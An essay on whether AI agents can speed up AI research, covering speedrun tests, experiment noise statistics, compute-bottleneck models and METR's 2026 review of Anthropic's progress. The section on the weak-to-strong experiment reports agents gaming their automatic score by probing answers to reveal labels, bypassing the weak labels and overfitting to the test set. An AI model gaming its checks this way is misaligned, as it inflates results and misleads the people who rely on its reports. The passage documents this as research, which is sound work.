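Testing was cheap for the human contestants. The two METR interviewed had each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." At $150 an hour, 16 hours of work costs about $2,400, far more than the computing for a typical record.

AI agents reverse these proportions because they can produce something to test almost immediately. METR started six models from record 78, gave each up to $10,000, and let them run experiments on 32 chips for up to five days. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

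The best two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cut training time by about 1.5% and 1%. At the human rate of $2,500 per 1%, $10,000 would have bought about 4%. The agents compared better with human labour on small budgets. METR's "expenditure horizon", the spending at which an agent and human labour achieve the same gain, was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain costs $10,000 in human work, the horizons rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

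The quality of the agents' proposals limited them at least as much as the test budget did. METR thinks the agents wasted many of their test runs, but that a more efficient set-up would mainly have let them reach the same point with fewer runs. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, but these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up, and several of the other ideas exploited the exact loss target.

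Wang (2026) reported in June that an AI system from a group called Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. This 3% gain is twice what METR's best agent had achieved earlier and more than double the average gain of recent records.

In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect tested two agents on another track of the contest, where only the optimizer and related settings may change and the aim is to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks and used about 14,000 chip-hours. They reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. The agents were good at tuning and combining methods that people had published, but they achieved no improvement when Prime Intellect required their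 ideas to be new.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test of 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a basic recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record had fallen to 2,600. Opus 4.8 closed 39% of this gap, and the newer Claude Fable 5 closed 82% in under nine days. The task was easier than METR's in one respect, because a basic recipe leaves more known improvements to find. Still, the difference between the two models suggests that we can learn little from METR's results about the best agents available a few months later.

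Almost all the models in this test found the same useful ideas. Prime Intellect attributes the gap in their results largely to how they ran and interpreted experiments. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single bad run, or blamed the idea for a bug in their own code. Stronger ones repeated borderline trials and came back to rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. A model that is better at deciding what to repeat can get more improvements out of a fixed number of runs.

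### Why smaller gains cost more to confirm

If a lab trains the same model twice with different random starting values, the results differ slightly. This run-to-run noise can hide a small improvement or look like one. Averaging over several runs reduces the noise, but only slowly as runs are added.

Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of s, and the laboratory runs both the old version and the new one n times. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of s√(2/n). For a difference d to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a result seriously, each version needs

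n = 8s²/d²

With noise of 0.3%, detecting a gain of 0.5% takes about 3 runs per version, and detecting a gain of 0.1% takes 72. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. This standard is lenient, because a real gain of the target size will measure less than two standard errors about half the time. To detect it four times out of five, the laboratory would need about twice as many runs.

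In the pipeline arithmetic at the start, the laboratory could test 150 changes a week. But usually the number of runs is fixed, so the laboratory can test fewer changes as the gains get smaller. Suppose it can do 600 runs a week and a quarter of the changes it tests work. If each working change gives a 0.5% gain, the laboratory can test 100 changes at six runs each, adopt 25 and gain about 13%. If each gives 0.1%, it can test only four changes at 150 runs each, adopt one and gain 0.1%. Making the improvements a fifth as large therefore cuts weekly progress by a factor of about 130.

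Running the old version many times in a single batch and reusing the average result would cut the number of test runs per candidate to about a quarter. Each halving of the gain would still quadruple the number of runs needed to detect it.

Noise in the speedrun is larger than in this example. The Yale students found that the loss varied by about 0.0014 from run to run. When they stopped training 30 steps early, out of 1,440, the loss rose by about 0.0038, so the noise is equivalent to about 11 steps, or 0.8% of the training time. By the formula, detecting a 1% saving takes about five runs per version, and detecting a 0.1% saving takes nearly 500. Each run lasts under two minutes, so a fair number of repeats is practical in the contest, but a laboratory whose trials take a day could not test many 0.1% improvements this way.

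To account for noise, the contest requires each new record to come with enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Changes that only make the code run faster, without affecting what the model learns, are exempt from this requirement.

A laboratory can get more out of a fixed test budget in several ways. The students ran each idea once, which was enough to eliminate about a third of them, and then gave the others eight runs. In Prime Intellect's test, the agents could also compare two recipes using the same random seed, the number that sets the starting values. Much of the noise is then common to both recipes and cancels out. Prime Intellect deliberately did not mention how small the remaining noise was, but the agents discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs. If a method like this halves the noise, the laboratory needs only a quarter as many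 runs.

Another option is to test changes in bundles. Ten changes worth 0.1% each add up to about 1%, which a single run per version can detect if the noise is 0.3%. But a bundle can include changes that have no effect or do some harm. In Prime Intellect's first experiment, the agents used about 5% of their runs to remove components and see whether they still helped. One thorough round of this improved the record by about 20 steps, because some components had been making the results worse.

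### The best of many noisy results

Fast agents make another statistical problem worse. If a laboratory tests many candidates and keeps the one with the best score, that score is likely to be partly due to luck.

In one common kind of agent loop, every trial gets the same short training time. If each trial takes four minutes, one machine can complete 360 a day, no matter how quickly the agent thinks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built such a loop, called autoresearch. Fortune (2026) reported that his agent ran 700 experiments in two days, an average of one every four minutes, and found 20 changes that improved the training of a small language model, or one per 35 experiments.

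If none of the 700 changes had any effect, about 16 would have beaten the old version by two standard errors by chance. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. This is good evidence that the changes worked as a group, with an average gain of about half a percent each, but some of the 20 may have contributed nothing.

When the total number of runs is fixed, testing more candidates leaves fewer runs for each. For example, suppose the true effects of candidate changes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and a single run has noise of 0.3%. A laboratory has 800 runs, knows precisely how good the old version is, and adopts the candidate with the best average.

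| Candidates tested | Runs for each | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's true gain, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 8 | 0.37% | 0.17% |
| 50 | 16 | 0.28% | 0.18% |
| 10 | 80 | 0.16% | 0.15% |

The laboratory gets a better result from testing ten candidates repeatedly than from testing 800 once. If it spreads its runs evenly, adding candidates beyond about 50 makes the outcome worse. It would do better to screen all the candidates quickly and repeat the tests on the promising ones, as the Yale students did. That makes the limit less severe, although a good candidate with an unlucky first run will still drop out.

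Testing 800 candidates once each also gives the most misleading results. If the laboratory adopted the winner of such a test every week for a year, its records would show a total improvement of 68%, but the model would have improved by only about 5%. People watching the records could believe the loop was working very well.

Testing the winner again and counting only the new runs corrects the exaggeration. METR did this by running each of its agents' claimed improvements at least 40 more times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both seemed to improve on record 78, but the new runs showed no gain for either, and the newer models' gains shrank. The extra runs use part of the same test budget without producing new improvements.

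### An automatic score in place of a reviewer

In the speedrun, the time and the loss show whether a change worked. Most research has no such score, so a person has to judge whether a result is good. An experiment at Anthropic shows how much faster agents can work on a problem with an automatic score, and how much their results depend on the quality of that score.

The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They want the stronger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The measure is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

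(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60%, training on correct labels gives 80%, and the new method gives 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two researchers spend seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences. The researchers' best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, including model training.

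Two people working seven eight-hour days put in 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at the hourly wage METR used. The agents cost a similar amount but worked about seven times as many hours. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because they were tuning earlier methods while the agents were free to invent their own.

The agents could work this quickly because no person had to assess their ideas. A computer held the correct labels and scored as many sets of predictions as the agents submitted. Each training run took less than two hours, and the agents read each other's findings and reused each other's code. Without human review, how fast ideas were adopted within the experiment depended on the number of agents and their compute.

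People still did a lot of work before and after the experiments. They chose a problem that had a usable score, built the datasets and removed patterns that would have let a model guess the answers. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions, and their final result was worse. This supports Salvaggio's concern that similar agents have similar ideas, but it also suggests a remedy that takes fairly little effort.

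Much of the human work went into stopping the agents from raising the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak model's labels irrelevant. Some agents changed their answer to one question at a time and watched whether the score went up, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and after they tried to block them, agents found new ones.

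The agents also overfit to the test set. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. This favors models that happen to do well on the particular questions in the test. Suppose a model answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly. A different set of 1,000 questions would typically change its score by about 1.3 percentage points. Among 100 equally good models that make unrelated mistakes, the best would appear about three points better than the average. Unlike ordinary run-to-run noise, this error would remain if the model were tested again on the same questions, and only new questions would reveal it. Repeated use can make public benchmarks unreliable in a similar way.

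Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. A limit that strict would take away most of the benefit of an automatic score. With any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and arrived at the same tricks.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents chose their methods using the same test. Wen and colleagues checked two of the methods on mathematics and programming data that the agents had not used to develop them. The best one worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. These results suggest that the agents found real improvements, though not all of them generalize.

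Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than proposing the methods would have. They now see evaluation design as the main bottleneck. People must still build a sound test for each new problem, watch for agents gaming it, and supply fresh data when the old test is no longer reliable, though they no longer have to judge every candidate. If this work takes two researchers a month per problem, running a hundred times as many agents would explore each problem more thoroughly but would not increase the number of problems that have a test.

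Results on small models are also an incomplete guide to larger ones, since some improvements disappear at larger scale and others appear only there. Wen and colleagues took one of the agents' better methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the small experiment, and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They had tried only the simplest way to extract the larger model's own judgements, which the method relies on, and they suspect it was not a good one.

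## Research compute at four leading labs

Trials like the one on Claude Sonnet 4 run on research compute, the computing power a company uses for experiments. It excludes training compute, which goes into the final training run of a released model.

The compute objection to a runaway self-improvement loop is that every experiment needs chips. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 researchers with a million AI researchers but has the same number of chips for experiments. The AI researchers may choose experiments more carefully and write the code faster, but beyond those gains, adding more of them achieves little. If the easy improvements also run out, each new one takes more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed number of chips slows.

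Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast, while the supply of chips grew at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The researchers guessed that 900 times as much labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast.

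### A ceiling on what more researchers can add

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is research compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today, so Y = 3 means progress is three times as fast as today. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and 1% more compute raises today's pace by α%. The exponent ρ determines how well labour and compute replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so the two are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if it is positive.

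Now hold K at 1 and let L grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula approaches

Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.4, progress can become at most 2^2.5, or about 5.7, times as fast, no matter how many researchers the company adds. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 2^5, or 32, times as fast.

If ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α). With equal weights and fixed compute, the pace of progress rises with the square root of labour, so 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast. Increasing compute 100 times as well would make it 100 times as fast. Fixed compute slows progress here but never caps it. Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa used to convert researcher uplift into progress, has this form, with a weight of 0.45 on compute.

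| Pace of progress, with equal weights and fixed compute | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

With ten times the labour, the pace differs by only about a third between the top and bottom rows, so a company that has grown its research staff tenfold will have trouble telling from its own history which row describes it. Expert opinion doesn't narrow this down much either. In the 2024 interviews, experts guessed that 900 times the labour would multiply the pace by 2 to 20, which corresponds to values of ρ from about −1 to −0.07.

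The ceilings also depend on the weight α. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of leading companies' research spending, which in a competitive market would make α about two-thirds. The ceilings then fall from 5.7 to 2.8 and from 32 to 7.6. Even at σ = 1, the pace would rise only with the cube root of labour. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the returns to automated research by a factor of three, which puts all of their estimates below the level needed for a loop with fixed compute to keep accelerating.

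### What the four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from data on AI companies. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on prices. Computing became far cheaper over this period relative to researchers' pay. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it should respond by buying much more compute per employee. Assuming that companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, the relationship is

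ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff. With σ = 0.5, compute per employee would rise about threefold. With σ = 1 it would rise tenfold, and with σ = 2 a hundredfold.

This raw-compute version gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. On that estimate, limited compute puts no ceiling on the pace of progress, and a chip shortage would not prevent explosive progress.

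But a fixed amount of computing may buy less useful research as models grow. An experiment on a model the size of GPT-2 says little about some problems that arise in a model a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated another version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models:

E = x × research compute / training compute

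Here x accounts for learning from smaller runs, so it is 1,000 if an experiment at a thousandth of full size is equally informative. This frontier-experiment version gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the ceiling is today's pace, and extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

The answer reverses because the price of one input falls in the raw-compute version and rises in the frontier-experiment version. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it, so that a full-size experiment costs ten times more. If the company meanwhile spends a growing share of its budget on compute, then in the raw-compute version it is switching to something that has become cheap, as it would with a substitute. In the frontier-experiment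 version, it is spending more on something that has become expensive instead of replacing it with staff, as it would with a complement.

Both results survive most changes to the sample:

| Data used | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

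The last row weakens the optimistic result more than Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They call all of these checks qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though a high one of about 325 times today's pace with equal weights.

The data are poor. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. In their main data, the number of frontier-size experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and the estimate of −0.10 depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed a lot. The method also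 assumes that companies could get the mix of compute and researchers they wanted, which is doubtful when chips are scarce and good researchers are hard to hire.

The disagreement is therefore over whether informative experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and Whitfill and Wu's study does more to identify that question than to answer it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) identify the same question in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Although their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, they call the evidence on compute mixed and ask for more data.

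### Raising the ceiling or avoiding it

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives the most detailed reply to the compute objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first points out that the usual ρ of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing, and that most such estimates use data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. He calls applying them to a millionfold increase in labour "heroic". This is a good reason to doubt that the ceiling is exactly 5.7, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is higher. The frontier-experiment version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate, which does use data from AI companies, implies a lower one.

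Davidson also thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given how much abundant, very capable researchers could do. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one. The median answer was six times, which is already above 5.7 without adding any researchers. If that is right, either ρ is closer to zero than −0.4 or better researchers contribute something the formula does not capture when it only counts researchers. But this is a guess by eight people, and some of the researchers interviewed in 2024 expected much less from 900 times the labour.

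A stronger argument is that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the pace whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling applies only if the supply of experiments is fixed, and a self-improvement loop would increase that supply.

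The objection is that companies use efficiency gains to build more capable models. If experiments must keep pace with those models, each experiment needs twice as much effective compute as before, and the company can run no more experiments than it could before. A company could avoid this by not enlarging its models for a while, but it would then mainly learn how to achieve existing abilities with less compute.

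Davidson answers that over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it has not. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that "small" experiments have grown too. Leading companies now run them on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is far less compute than a full training run uses but far more than researchers had a few years ago. Such mid-sized experiments may be large enough to show what works. Past progress may therefore show that companies can do without full-size experiments, but not that they could have kept improving algorithms without making their smaller experiments larger.

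### Advances that appear only at scale

Smaller experiments are the most direct way around a shortage of chips, but their value depends on whether good ideas look good in small models. Josephson's guest post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes a test of this by his group at the University of Chicago. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

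They divided past advances into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help large models but do little for small ones or even harm them. They measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to get the same result. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and classed it as compute-dependent. Two compute-independent advances, layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings, each gave a gain of about 1.7 times.

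They then trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters with and without several of these changes. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Type | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus faster attention code | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
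| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Someone who had tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would have dropped it, because the old method reached the same result with about half the training. On the larger model, the two methods were nearly equal. This fits the idea of compute-dependent advances, but neither of the two compute-dependent advances ever beat the old method, so the evidence that they help at large scale comes from other people's results. The combined gain from the compute-independent changes also fell by almost half between the smaller and larger models. This doesn't fit the classification well, and it suggests that small tests can overestimate an idea's benefit as well as underestimate it.

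Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain so far. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the direction of this claim. The researchers started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed modern improvements from small models, one at a time and in combination, they could explain a factor of less than 10. Improvements they could not test themselves added less than another factor of 10.

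Most of the rest seems to come from gains that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach modest performance and 29 times as much to reach a better level. This trend and one other scale-dependent change, when extended to the largest models of 2023, account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms may therefore have kept improving partly because compute kept growing, which weakens Davidson's argument from history.

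However, Gundlach and colleagues measured all this with models of fewer than 30 million parameters. The transformer's growing advantage appeared as a difference in slope across a series of small runs. Researchers might recognise many compute-dependent advances without a large experiment if they test an idea at several small sizes and look for a trend, such as sparse attention's rise from 0.52 to 0.96, instead of relying on a single score.

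The study's other scale-dependent change shows how this can go wrong. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used smaller runs to decide how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Their rule recommended too little data, partly because the runs were so small. Following it did almost no harm within the range they had tested, and the harm grew only as models became larger. DeepMind published a better rule in 2022. Better researchers might have avoided some of the mistakes in the first analysis, but a trend that holds in small runs can still fail at larger scales, and researchers can only find that out with a larger run.

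### Choosing better experiments

More compute does little for researchers who choose bad experiments. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI agent repeated eight research tasks on much faster chips, and the automatic review score of its papers went from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that the agent's experiment design was holding it back. The production function also allows for this, because it treats labour and compute alike. If good research labour is scarce, that limits how much extra compute can help.

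Better researchers can also learn more from the same chips by designing more informative experiments and stopping failing ones early, and Davidson counts on this. The 2024 interviewees' estimates of the speed-up from better-designed experiments ranged from 10% to a factor of five.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant had 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40 scores 2.

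The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In the production function, choosing experiments 2.3 times as well has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much research compute, so it would raise a ceiling of 5.7 to about 13. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. If that trend continued and applied to research at AI companies, the ceiling would rise sixteenfold in a year, and a fixed supply of chips would soon limit progress much less.

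There are reasons to doubt that it will carry over so neatly. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching good solutions is improving much more quickly than the quality of their solutions. The tasks also fit on a single chip and come with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a new component, which matters if future progress depends on inventions comparable to the transformer, but the human experts' submissions contained none either.

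Jaffe and Sherburn also directly tested whether more thinking can replace experiments by making Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for results. It became about 1.4 times as efficient with its research compute, but the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%. Thinking also takes chips, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats shortages of compute for running AI researchers and of compute for running their experiments as separate possibilities.

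Davidson's last argument is that a company needs only one way to improve AI that requires few large experiments. It could give existing models better tools and instructions, fine-tune them for particular tasks or have them produce training data. One of the 2024 interviewees said that fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute. The tests by Sanderson and Gundlach covered only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so they are not evidence against these methods. But nobody has shown that such improvements can continue for long without a new base model, which would require a large and time-consuming training run.

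Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would not hold back a software-driven explosion until its late stages. The table shows a somewhat tighter limit than that conclusion implies. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, so the lower value already cuts the speed of progress by a factor of about three. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year.

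A company could learn more by experimenting on its own research. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. The budgets would have to differ a lot to distinguish between values of ρ. With equal weights, a team with 1% of the usual compute would keep 10% of its output if ρ is 0, 6% if it is −0.2 and 4% if it is −0.4. Even a clear result would apply only to the model sizes the teams could train, and checking whether their discoveries work in the largest models would take as much compute as a frontier training run.

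## The measured speed-ups at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Whitfill and Wu had to estimate AI companies' spending on staff and chips from job advertisements and news reports. In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got better evidence about the pace of progress. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks, and OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. Both sources show faster progress in 2026, but they show less clearly how close either company is to a capacity limit.

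### What METR found at Anthropic

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Its researchers interviewed about 15 staff. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

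METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another language model can grade.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

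That estimate depends on models the public cannot use. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of these models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. thezvi notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic had calculated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the trend.

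METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but METR considers this number very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by helping people and contributes little entirely on its own. Anthropic's own figures from September are consistent with this. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that the company found Claude led 26% of the work and collaborated on about 90%. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to about 1.35, so most of a doubling would have to come from the work that people still lead.

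METR also gives reasons why the index could exaggerate the change. Progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later period look fast. Models may also have improved less on messy tasks that are hard to grade. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that three had sped up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The fourth, a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

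Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a broader version of this objection. Naam points out that from June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could reliably finish inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. This casts more doubt on the forecasts than on the acceleration, since a pace can double and still fall short of a very steep prediction. Naam also had little data from Anthropic.

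### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's findings depend on the redacted material. METR kept the right to disclose this, as well as how much access it had and the fact that Anthropic had made redactions.

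Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would help other developers go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

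Anthropic's agreement is some evidence that METR did not badly overstate the speed-up, although a company about to sell shares might not object to a report that its research is accelerating. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. They also mention some disagreement within METR's team. METR was also willing to criticise Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

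The redactions matter most for capacity limits, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks and left only the conclusion public. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would significantly slow progress over the next 12 months. METR says it is not confident in this assessment, and that its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information.

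That list leaves out human attention, although earlier in the year Anthropic had called code review a bottleneck. Readers cannot tell whether METR examined code review and found no problem, or found a problem and described it in a passage that was redacted.

### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff describe a much larger change than the index shows. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

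Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which Kwa used for his estimates from code output, helps to compare the two numbers:

progress = uplift^0.55 × research compute^0.45

All three quantities are relative to a starting value of 1. If research compute stays at 1, an uplift of 12 makes progress 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires an uplift of only 1.9^(1/0.55), or about 3.2. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to uplifts between about 2.1 and 6.5.

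A need for compute therefore explains part of the gap, since a 12-fold gain in labour shrinks to a fourfold gain in progress. On Greenblatt's formula, the staff must still have overestimated by a factor of nearly four. Other versions of the production function from the previous section give quite different answers:

| How labour and compute combine | Progress with 12 times the labour | Uplift needed for 1.9 times the progress | Ceiling on progress |
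|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's formula | 3.9 | 3.2 | none |
| σ = 1, two-thirds of the weight on compute | 2.3 | 6.9 | none |
| σ = 0.71, equal weights | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| σ = 0.71, two-thirds of the weight on compute | 1.8 | 17 | 2.8 |

The index fits both rows equally well. In the bottom row, the staff's estimate is about right. They are around 12 times as productive, but fixed research compute limits the effect to less than a doubling, and even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress at most 2.8 times as fast. In the top row, the staff's estimate is badly wrong, and there is no ceiling on the speed-up.

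An independent estimate of uplift would help to choose between them. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 is much closer to the top row, but it covers only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, before Anthropic had its latest models.

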